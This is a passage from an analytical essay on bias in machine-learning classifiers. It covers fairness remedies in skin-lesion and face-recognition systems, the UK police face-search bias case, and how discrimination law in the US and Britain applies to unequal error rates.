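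| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Worst-group training left both groups worse off in five of the seven collections. Both groups gained in only one, a set of photographs of skin conditions grouped by skin type. There, the training raised the worse-off group's AUC from 0.884 to 0.901 and narrowed the gap from 2.9 to 1.9 points. But the two groups in that set were almost equal in size, so the result provides little evidence about how the training works when one group has a severe shortage of images.

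The most reliable method was to alter the training images at random, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the network trains on more varied images. Tan and colleagues recommend it for improving both fairness and accuracy. Their results support the claim about accuracy better than the one about fairness, because the gap between the groups widened slightly in five of the seven collections. The worse-off group usually improved, but the better-off group improved more.

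They also suspect that Waterbirds makes the problem look too easy, because a background is easier to ignore than differences between groups of people. Larger general-purpose models did not reliably have smaller gaps either. As the LLaVA family grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by less than three points while the average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

Other recent results are mixed. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* found that separate models improved the AUC for all three skin-type groups, whereas separate classifiers did poorly in the benchmark above. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied two remedies to software that reconstructs medical scans before a classifier processes them. The better remedy reduced differences between the sexes by a median of only 16.5%.

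### Choosing the wrong groups

A remedy can also fail because the developer applies it to the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Later research found that the classifier was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were more common in one sex. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the classifier performed equally well on men and women.

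Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with pacemakers. In their training set, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. The set already had equal numbers of men and women, so balancing by sex would not have removed the misleading link. They trained 306 models on four datasets with many different groupings, and some groupings gave worse results than no remedy. A developer can therefore find a gap by auditing by sex and still not know which groups to rebalance.

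### Changing the threshold

A developer can reduce missed cancers on dark skin without retraining the classifier, by lowering the score at which it flags a lesion for those patients. Suppose 10,000 patients with dark skin include 20 with cancer. At the ordinary threshold, the classifier misses 8 cancers and wrongly flags 499 healthy people. At a lower threshold, it misses 3 but wrongly flags 1,996. The hospital finds five more cancers but makes about 1,500 more needless referrals, all of them for patients with dark skin. Better images could reduce both kinds of error, but changing the threshold reduces one while increasing the other. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each person's group, which is rarely possible when a camera scans strangers.

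The alternative is to change the threshold for everyone. British police can search more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* (Quinn) reports that tests of this search gave false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were losing leads.

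That fall overstates what the police gave up, because some of the lost matches must have been false. The figures don't show how many were correct, so we can't judge from them whether the reversal was reasonable.

Computer Weekly reported on another British test of live face recognition, which found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. At that setting, the system falsely matched only about one person in 6,000, so a test with 60,000 scans would produce about ten false matches. That is too few to compare several groups, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equality.

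### Declining to predict, or not deploying

A classifier can also withhold a prediction when a case is unlike its training data, and refer the patient to a doctor. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) tested ways of recognising skin conditions that were missing from the training set. A combination of varied models distinguished these from conditions in the training set better than the comparison method did for every skin type. The improvement was largest for the two darkest types, at 17 points of AUC, but there were too few of those patients to draw a confident conclusion.

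Referring a patient is much safer than giving a false "benign" result if a doctor is available. If the classifier refers 5% of patients with light skin and 50% of those with dark skin, and the wait for a dermatologist is six months, the error gap may close, but patients with dark skin may have worse access to care. The developer should therefore report, for each group, how often the classifier declines to answer and how often it is wrong when it does answer.

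The last option is not to use the system. Whether this helps depends on what replaces it. When Amsterdam shelved its model, the city's caseworkers were still biased and wrongly investigated women more often than men. Withdrawing the skin classifier would protect patients who might cancel an appointment because of a false "benign" result, but could harm those who wouldn't get their skin checked without it. A hospital could use it only on light skin while the developer collects more images. That would avoid the worst errors, but patients with dark skin would lack a service that others receive.

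The Home Office chose to keep the British police search running while it prepared a replacement, which it said had shown no statistically significant bias in tests. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the classifier improves for the worse-off group or because it gets worse for the better-off group. If a classifier is right for 95% of one group and 85% of another, a version that is right for 80% of both has no accuracy gap. Philosophers call this levelling down, and here it harms even the worse-off group, for which accuracy falls from 85% to 80%.

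Zietlow and colleagues found that this was common in computer vision. They trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise features such as eyeglasses while trying to equalise results for men and women. They tested many existing methods, including sampling the smaller group more often and penalising the gap, and all of them lowered accuracy for both sexes compared with ordinary training. Measures of fairness still improved, because accuracy fell further in the group that had started with higher accuracy.

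They explain this by dividing error into noise, misfit and variance. A large network makes almost no errors on its training images for either group, so a penalty on the training gap has nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes mostly from a difference in variance. A method that doesn't reduce that variance can still shrink the gap by making the network worse overall, and in the extreme case random guessing treats both groups equally.

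Zietlow and colleagues tried to reduce the variance instead, by generating artificial faces that blended features of real ones. They divided the photographs into four groups, by sex and by whether the feature being classified was present, and generated more faces for the worst-off group. Accuracy for that group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with only two groups, accuracy rose overall and by a quarter of a point for the worse-off sex, yet the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the more accurate model. Zietlow and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a model by its error on the worst-off group.

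The ethical objection to levelling down, which Thomsen raised about the hospital's diagnoses, is that a change can't be an improvement if it benefits nobody. The egalitarian reply is even less persuasive here, because the worse-off group also gets worse results.

Tan and colleagues turn the objection into a test, which a remedy passes only if no group has a higher expected loss than it would under ordinary training. This rules out levelling down, but it also rules out some changes that many people would accept. Suppose a hospital could lower the skin classifier's miss rate on dark skin from 40% to 20% by letting the rate on light skin rise from 5% to 6%. With 200 cancers a year on dark skin and 5,000 on light skin, it would catch 40 more cancers on dark skin and miss 50 more on light skin. This trade fails the test, and a hospital that counted only the total number of missed cancers would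 also reject it. A hospital that gave priority to the patients at greatest risk might accept it. The test also assumes that each group is owed the results it gets under ordinary training, although light-skinned patients may do well under it only because developers collected many more images of light skin.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers often have several models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models each make 1,000 errors on 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 have light skin and 1,000 have dark skin. The first makes 800 errors on patients with light skin and 200 on patients with dark skin, so its error rates are about 9% and 20%. The second makes 900 and 100, an error rate of 10% for both groups. A company that chooses the first model needs a reason other than overall accuracy, because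 the second is just as accurate.

Multiplicity can arise even when developers change nothing on purpose. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared skin-condition classifiers trained with the same procedure. Their overall accuracy was similar, but their accuracy within particular skin types varied more, especially for types II and IV. The paper calls these results exploratory, since accuracy on small groups varies more by chance.

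Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how much fairness a developer could gain without losing much accuracy. They started from the most accurate predictions possible and calculated the cost of changing some of them. If p_i is the probability that the answer for person i is "yes", and N is the number of people, then:

accuracy lost = (1/N) × sum of |2p_i − 1| over everyone whose prediction changes

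Changing a prediction lowers expected accuracy very little when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. If a loan applicant has a 51% chance of repaying, predicting "yes" is right 51% of the time and predicting "no" 49%. Changing 100 such predictions from "yes" to "no" among 10,000 people would produce two fewer correct predictions on average, lowering expected accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. If those 100 people each had a 95% chance of repaying, the same change would lower it by 0.9 points.

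Dai and colleagues applied this to three widely used datasets on credit, income and health. They measured the gap between two groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction, such as "will repay". Eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the credit and health data, and by slightly more than two points in the income data.

A company that picks a model on accuracy alone will usually miss the fairest one available. Among randomly chosen models within two percentage points of the best accuracy on the credit data, only about one in 40 reduced the gap by 46% or more. This is part of the case for a legal duty to search for fairer models.

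These results show what is possible in principle. Dai and colleagues count any list of answers as a model, including lists that no normal training method would produce, and they had to estimate the true probabilities. To equalise positive predictions, their method changes the predictions for the most uncertain cases in each group. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, so the method needs to know each person's group. They also note that *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, because finding the fairest model can be computationally very hard and a model that looks fairer during the search may not stay fairer on new people.

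In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, last-layer retraining seemed to leave both groups at least as well off in all seven collections on the validation images used to select models, but in only two on the test images. A developer who tries hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap may have picked one whose gap is small by chance, particularly if the smaller group has few test cases. The developer needs to confirm the result on a separate test set with enough people from each group.

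Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though companies often claim there is. Multiplicity is one reason, and another is that accuracy depends on what the developer chose to predict. If the health-care program had predicted illness instead of cost, it would have looked less accurate when checked against patients' bills but would have been better at finding sick people. A trade-off can still exist in a particular case, as the income data suggest, but a company that relies on one should have measured it.

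### The price of data from under-represented people

Collecting more data often works better than adjusting a model afterwards, but Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting it from specific groups can burden them with surveillance or bypass their consent.

In 2019, Google was preparing a face-unlock feature for its Pixel 4 phone. Earlier face recognition systems had done worse on darker skin, partly because their training sets contained few Black faces, and Google said it wanted more representative data. Contractors from the staffing firm Randstad offered people $5 gift cards in exchange for face scans. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) reports that some of the workers told the Daily News they had been instructed to target homeless people, who would be unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media.

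Former contractors also said they obtained consent by presenting the scan as a "selfie game" or a survey and pressing people to sign the form without reading it, according to an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019). Accounts of Google's part differ. Some workers said its managers gave the instruction about homeless people. The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* noted that one of the Daily News's sources had said no Google manager was present when Randstad sent contractors to find Black homeless people in Atlanta. In an email about the case, Google executives said their goal was a fair and secure feature that worked across skin tones and face shapes.

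If the workers' accounts are accurate, the good purpose doesn't excuse the method. A signature is little evidence of consent if the person believes she is playing a game. A larger payment wouldn't have solved that problem, and might have put more pressure on people who badly needed money. The project also asked people who probably couldn't afford the phone to give up their privacy so that the phone would work better for its buyers. Since a person can't change her face the way she can change a stolen password, a scan collected for one purpose could expose her to other uses for years.

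Sony's FHIBE benchmark shows that collecting data with consent is possible, but it takes time and money. FHIBE covers fewer than 2,000 people and was built for testing, and a training set might need many times that number. A developer can reasonably include the expense of proper consent when estimating the cost of a repair, but shouldn't omit it to make the repair look cheap, because the people whose data is then used without proper consent are often the ones the system already serves worst.

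## Who is responsible, and when ignorance excuses

A developer who could easily have closed a gap in the training data may not have known it existed. Her ignorance excuses her only if she had no good reason to look for the gap. As Stinson argues, whether she is to blame is a separate question from where in the system the bias arose.

### Location and responsibility

Bias can enter a machine-learning system when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or use it. Stinson calls the stage where bias enters the "location" of the bias. Responsibility depends on what people intended, knew and ought to have known, rather than on location. Programmers with good intentions can still build a biased model.

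Heather Douglas defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence as overlooking a risk one should have seen. Someone who knowingly takes a reasonable risk, as surgeons often do, is neither reckless nor negligent.

A shortage of photographs biases the skin classifier's data in each of the following cases, but the blame differs. If the company's own test showed that the program missed 40% of cancers on dark skin, and the company sold it without a warning, it was reckless. If the company never tested the program on dark skin, despite years of published warnings, it was negligent. If a supplier lied about what the photographs showed, much of the blame belongs to the supplier. If the company tested carefully, but doctors had unknowingly recorded some of the test cancers as benign, perhaps nobody is to blame.

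The Toronto school boards are harder to judge. Their alphabetical class lists left children with Z surnames waiting for teachers. The cause of the delay is easy to find, but correcting the data, the remedy LeCun favoured in the PULSE dispute, was not an option because the data were the children's own surnames.

It is less clear whether the boards should have foreseen the result. Schools use alphabetical order all the time, and it would have done no harm if every class had been given a teacher. But surnames are distributed very unevenly across racial groups. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. She places the case in a grey area between an innocent accident and negligence.

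Timing might help settle whether the boards were negligent. They may have had no reason to expect a shortage when they drew up the lists. Once they knew that some classes would have no teacher, they could have drawn lots to decide which classes would wait. If they had that chance and never considered who was at the end of the list, the charge of negligence is stronger.

Stinson's clearer example of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a classifier to recognise "criminality" from the shape of people's faces. They apparently didn't anticipate any harm, but Francis Galton had tried something similar in the 19th century as part of his work on eugenics, and there was plenty of published evidence that courts convict some groups more readily than others. Stinson concludes that Wu and Zhang should have known better.

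She also describes cases in which discrimination isn't accidental, yet no individual researcher is at fault. Photograph collections lack diversity partly because computer science departments lack it too, and because research opportunities are concentrated in certain countries. Researchers who inherit such a collection didn't cause the problem, but they can still check how it affects their own systems.

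### The duty to test

Failing to analyse a classifier's errors by group has to count as a fault in itself, at least when a test was practical and there was some reason to expect a gap. If ignorance were always an excuse, a company that never tested its classifier on dark skin would be in a better moral position than one that tested it, found a gap and sold it anyway, and companies would have a reason not to test.

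A small test can catch a serious problem. In a test of 20 confirmed cancers on dark skin, a classifier with a 5% miss rate would miss one on average, while a classifier with a 40% miss rate would miss eight. Twenty cases are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but eight misses would be enough to stop a launch.

Developers can't test every group, though. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 combinations. Estimating a 10% error rate to within two points takes 860 images per group, as calculated earlier, so a full audit would take 51,600 images. The duty to test therefore has to focus on groups for which a developer has reason to expect problems. That reason can come from earlier audits or from ordinary knowledge. For example, anyone who has watched left-handers write might suspect that exam-reading software trained on right-handers' handwriting would make more errors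 on theirs.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. During the PULSE dispute, LeCun held engineers more responsible than researchers, arguing that bias does much more damage in a product than in an academic paper. Deployers also know things that researchers can't, such as who will use the system, how good the photographs will be and what threshold will apply. A researcher who tests a prototype on sharp portraits can't say how it will perform on footage from a car park.

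The argument for holding researchers responsible is that other people usually build on or use their work. PULSE's creators, for example, built it on another team's face generator. The people who train a model also know what data they used, which a buyer may never learn. And it is cheaper for the maker to test the model than for each buyer to do so. If 40 police forces buy the same software and a proper audit costs £50,000, separate audits would cost £2 million in total, while the maker could do one for £50,000.

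These arguments support two duties. The maker should report the system's errors by group, and the deployer should check that the results hold for its own photographs, threshold and population. Neither will do so if each assumes that the other already has.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects deployers to help prevent unequal errors. It audited five police forces that use face recognition and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It wanted forces to improve in several areas, including checking that their systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

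### The police face search before September 2024

The face search of custody photographs in Britain's Police National Database shows how responsibility can change as people learn more. The biometrics commissioner, Alastair MacGregor, did not learn that forces had uploaded 12 million photographs and switched on the search until five days after it went live, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. He wrote to a chief constable that legal and political problems might soon follow. In 2017, his successor, Paul Wiles, warned that the uneven quality of the photographs could lead to "false intelligence or wrongful allegations". Neither of these early warnings was about unequal errors between groups.

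The police upgraded the search in 2021 with software from the German company Cognitec. NIST had reported in 2019 that false positive rates differed widely between groups in many algorithms, so the Home Office, which bought the software, had good reason to test for this. It did so in 2022. Wilding and Boffey report that the upgraded system returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but produced more false positives for women than for men and varied in performance between racial groups.

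From that point, the Home Office knew that some gap existed, though the published accounts don't include how large it was in the 2022 tests. In the winter of 2023, it commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it was also working to increase the number of face searches significantly. Waiting for the results before expanding the searches would have been more cautious.

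### September and October 2024

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the NPL had found more false matches for photographs of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change a month after making it. Forces had complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

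The same documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. So the council knew it would lose that reduction if it reversed the change. The public learned of the bias only in December 2025, 14 months after the reversal.

### What the published figures show

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the detailed results. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. They searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had added to the database and 3,914 for those who weren't in it.

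With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a match when the right person isn't in the database. The table shows how the threshold affects both kinds of search. The last four columns give the false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match.

| Threshold | Right person found | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
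|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, almost entirely because of errors on women.

The 0.04% rate for white people is very imprecise. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that one volunteer's photographs produced all the false positives in that group. Any ratio that depends on this rate is also very imprecise, including the widely reported finding that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. But there is little doubt that the gap exists, because the true rate for Black women is probably between 5% and 15%, given a margin of about five percentage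 points.

The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. However, the Home Office said the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the table, only thresholds of 0.8 and below reach 99%, and the gap is large at all of them. The police were therefore probably searching at a setting where the bias was substantial.

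A false match mainly endangers people whose photographs are already in the database. The NPL estimated which groups these people would belong to if the search photographs had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they account for about 1% of arrests among the six groups. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with about 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

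The test database exaggerates this effect for Black women, because they appear in a sixth of its photographs and presumably in a much smaller share of those in the police database. But the police database is about 100 times larger, and larger databases usually produce more false matches, so the rates in the table can't simply be applied to police work. The NPL also notes that the mix of people police search for can have a greater effect on who gets wrongly matched than the software's bias does.

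A high threshold creates a different gap. At 0.9, the software found 99% of the Asian men who were in the database but only 83% of the Black men. The software could therefore be less useful for identifying a missing Black man, but a missed match wouldn't lead police to an innocent person.

### What the higher threshold cost

These results allow a rough estimate of how many correct matches police lost in 2024. Suppose the council had raised the threshold to 0.9 and the software worked as well on police photographs as it did in the test. It would then produce no false positives and find 92% of the people in the database. Since 14% of searches returned a match, about 15% of searches must have been for someone in the database. Before the change, 56% of searches returned a match, so nearly three-quarters of those results would have contained only innocent people. The police would have lost a correct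 match in only about one search in 100.

But police often search with stills from security cameras, and the test photographs were mostly clear. A poor photograph lowers the right person's score too, so many of the lost leads may have been correct. To find out, the police would have needed to record how each lead turned out.

The council could also have tried a setting in between. On the test photographs, a threshold of 0.85 found 97.4% of the people in the database and reduced the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. This threshold might have worked less well on poor-quality photographs, but a trial would have shown whether forces could keep more of their leads without going back to the old setting.

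### Whether training data caused the gap

Nobody has shown that a shortage of training data caused these errors. The NPL tested the finished software and didn't examine Cognitec's training data. Under-representation is a plausible cause, given NIST's explanation of similar gaps, but so are other choices Cognitec made in building the software.

The software's age may also have contributed to the errors. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, with improvements in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office might therefore have reduced the errors by upgrading, although better overall results don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups.

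The police could limit the harm without knowing what caused the bias. They had already reduced the bias by raising the threshold, and they could have told officers which groups the software was most likely to match wrongly. As Stinson's distinction implies, people can be responsible for continuing to use a biased system even if nobody knows where its bias came from.

### The case for keeping the search running

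The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator looks at the photographs the software returns and passes on only those she considers a match. An investigating officer then checks the match and must look for other evidence before acting. The department says these safeguards existed before the NPL's tests and protect the public from the software's bias.

The Home Office also argues that the search is valuable. Its *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) reported that face searches could identify people in minutes instead of about 14 days. A two-week delay matters if a suspect is likely to attack someone else. The search can also identify missing or dead people. Police forces run about 25,000 searches of the national database a month, so a large fall in correct matches could leave many crimes unsolved.

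By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Wilding and Boffey count more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. If forces reliably detected and reported wrongful arrests, the lack of reports would be strong evidence that the human checks worked.

The Home Office also acted on the results. It bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and had the NPL test it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests says that police can use the new software at settings where it is highly accurate and shows no significant differences between groups. Police leaders reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the search.

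### How well the safeguards worked

The main weakness in this defence is that the NPL tested only the software and didn't measure what the officers who check its results achieve. Even a very good check might not remove the inequality. If officers caught 99% of false matches in every group, they would cut the number of innocent suspects a hundredfold, but the remaining suspects would still come disproportionately from the groups the software gets wrong most often.

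The lack of reported arrests was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It didn't cover people whom police questioned but didn't arrest, and suspects may never learn of a search. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT.

An arrest soon showed how the checks could fail. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, who is Asian, for a burglary 100 miles away after a face search wrongly matched him to the suspect. Officers took him into custody even though he had offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Russell Webster, a criminal justice writer, dates the wrongful arrest of an Asian man after a face search to January 2026.

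Briefly's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* quotes Choudhury as saying that the suspect looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. If he is right, either the operator or the investigating officer should have noticed the differences. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest produced another photograph, which he fears will lead to more false matches.

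An innocent man was arrested after a false match passed both of the human checks on which the Home Office relied. His arrest alone can't establish that the software's higher error rate for Asian people was to blame, since false matches happen in every group.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators hadn't always looked for enough other evidence before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately. Some users had searched with blurred photographs or ones showing several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who shouldn't have been in the database were exposed to false matches.

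Police made 291,341 face searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The article also reports that forces didn't always record their use of the search. At that scale, human checks have to be extremely reliable. If 100,000 of those searches returned only innocent people, and officers wrongly accepted a match in one of every 1,000, they would still make suspects of 100 innocent people a year.

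The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had expected the replacement to start operating in 2026, but the finding suggests that forces were still using the old software when the inspectors examined it.

### When the defect became an ethical failure

The earliest plausible date is 2021, when police began using the upgraded software. NIST's results were already public, so installing it without checking for differences between groups would have been negligent. But the Home Office tested it the following year. Testing after the upgrade instead of before deserves only fairly mild criticism if the tests led to prompt action.

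From 2022, the Home Office could no longer say it was unaware of any gap. It kept the search running while it arranged a better test, which might have been reasonable if the first results showed only small differences, but waiting until 2024 to raise the threshold was much harder to justify if they showed differences like those in the NPL's table. The evidence for an ethical failure at this stage is incomplete without the size of the earlier gap.

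The case is strongest for October 2024. The police chiefs knew about the bias, had already reduced it and chose to restore the old threshold. By Douglas's definition, that was reckless if the risk was unreasonable. The chiefs could reply that a fall from 56% to 14% threatened investigations into serious crimes, and that officers would check every match. That is a good reason to restore some of the lost leads, but it doesn't explain why the chiefs needed the old setting for every search, when they could have limited it to the most serious crimes or tried a setting in between.

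The secrecy makes the decision harder to defend. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. If the regulator had known in 2024, it could have asked for evidence that the human checks worked before anyone relied on them. Defence lawyers could also have questioned matches more closely if they had known which groups were most at risk.

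Essex Police handled a similar problem differently. It paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. It did so before the regulator's audit began, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because pausing a few local deployments is less disruptive than restricting a search that every force uses. But the pause shows that a force can act on evidence of a risk before anyone has proved harm.

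Dating the chiefs' blame from January 2026, when the first wrongful arrest connected with the search became known, makes it depend on luck. A driver who speeds past a school is reckless even if no child steps into the road. Choudhury's arrest gave the public evidence of the danger, but it didn't change what the chiefs had known 15 months earlier. The January date does fit Thomsen's account better, and someone who thinks an unequal error is wrong only when it causes harm might choose it.

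Several parties share the blame. The police chiefs' council restored the threshold after forces pressed for it, the Home Office ran the tests and didn't tell the regulator, and individual officers acted on matches without checking them properly. Cognitec's share is harder to judge, because the published evidence doesn't show what the company knew about the errors or what it told its customer.

The police could end up in the same position with the replacement software. The Home Office says that police can consider changing the software's settings nationally as a matter of operational policy. If forces find that the fair settings produce too few leads, they may again ask for a lower threshold, and this time they will know from the start that it could make the results unfair.

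## Where the law draws the line

Recklessness of the kind Douglas describes is neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking the law. Laws on unequal treatment mostly use one of three tests. The table shows what a claimant or regulator would have to prove under each, and how the skin classifier would probably fare.

| Test | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Skin classifier |
|---|---|---|
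| Intent | Someone chose the system in order to treat a group worse | Lawful, unless its makers wanted that result |
| Unequal effect | The system puts a group at a disadvantage, without enough justification | Possibly unlawful, if the law covers medical software and lets patients sue |
| Reasonable care | Those responsible skipped steps that a careful organisation would have taken | Probably unlawful, if nobody tested it on dark skin |

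Courts apply the intent test under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies. In *Washington v Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not make the test unconstitutional. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v Feeney*, it upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured military veterans for state jobs, although nearly all veterans were men. Legislators had surely foreseen the effect on women, but the court required proof that they acted because of that effect and not merely in spite of it.

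Under this test, a public hospital could know that the skin classifier missed 40% of cancers on dark skin and still use it without violating the Constitution. Intent is a poor test for most data gaps because hardly anyone leaves a group out of a training set to hurt it.

### The steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate impact is the American name for liability based on unequal effect. It dates from *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs, although white employees hired before these requirements did the same jobs well without meeting them. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful without finding that the company had meant to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote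 the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

A claim under Title VII has three steps. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a screening program selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interviews.

1. The claimant identifies a specific practice, here the program, and proves that it causes a disparity. Under a rule of thumb from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate suggests a problem. The women's rate is 20% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 67%. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference.
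2. The employer must prove that the program is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for example by showing that people with high scores do better work.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Perhaps her expert retrains the program on more examples of successful women. The new version predicts performance equally well and selects 260 men and 240 women, a ratio of 92%.

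The third step is the most useful for data gaps, since collecting more examples is an obvious alternative. Model multiplicity also helps, because an employer can often choose among equally accurate models. But the claimant must find the alternative, and the employer or its supplier holds the data and software she would need. If the company never looked for a better model, it also has none to disclose. These obstacles are the practical argument for making developers search for alternatives themselves.

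The law also limits which alternatives employers may use. The 1991 amendments forbid them to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, which rules out the group-specific thresholds in Dai and colleagues' method. Choosing a fairer model is safer if the employer does so before using it. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates qualified.

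### Why selection rates can miss unequal errors

Disparate impact claims usually rely on a difference in selection rates, not in error rates. In the earlier example, there are 100,000 patients with light skin and 100,000 with dark skin, and cancer is a tenth as common in the dark-skinned group. The classifier flags 5.9% of the patients with light skin and 5.1% of those with dark skin. The ratio is 86%, so the classifier passes the four-fifths rule even though it misses 40% of cancers on dark skin and only 5% on light skin. Training on more images cuts the 40% miss rate to 5% but barely changes the ratio.

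Courts don't have to use the four-fifths rule in a medical case, and a patient could describe the disadvantage as missed cancers instead. She would first need a law that lets her sue. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. But the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce Title VI regulations on unequal effects, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Courts have disagreed about whether the later Affordable Care Act lets patients sue over such effects.

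A British patient would have a more direct route. Under the Equality Act 2010, a service provider commits indirect discrimination if its practice puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage and the provider can't show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

### After the April 2025 executive order

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of discrimination at work, then moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. These changes matter to the patient with a missed melanoma because it was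 mainly federal agencies that could have enforced such rules for her.

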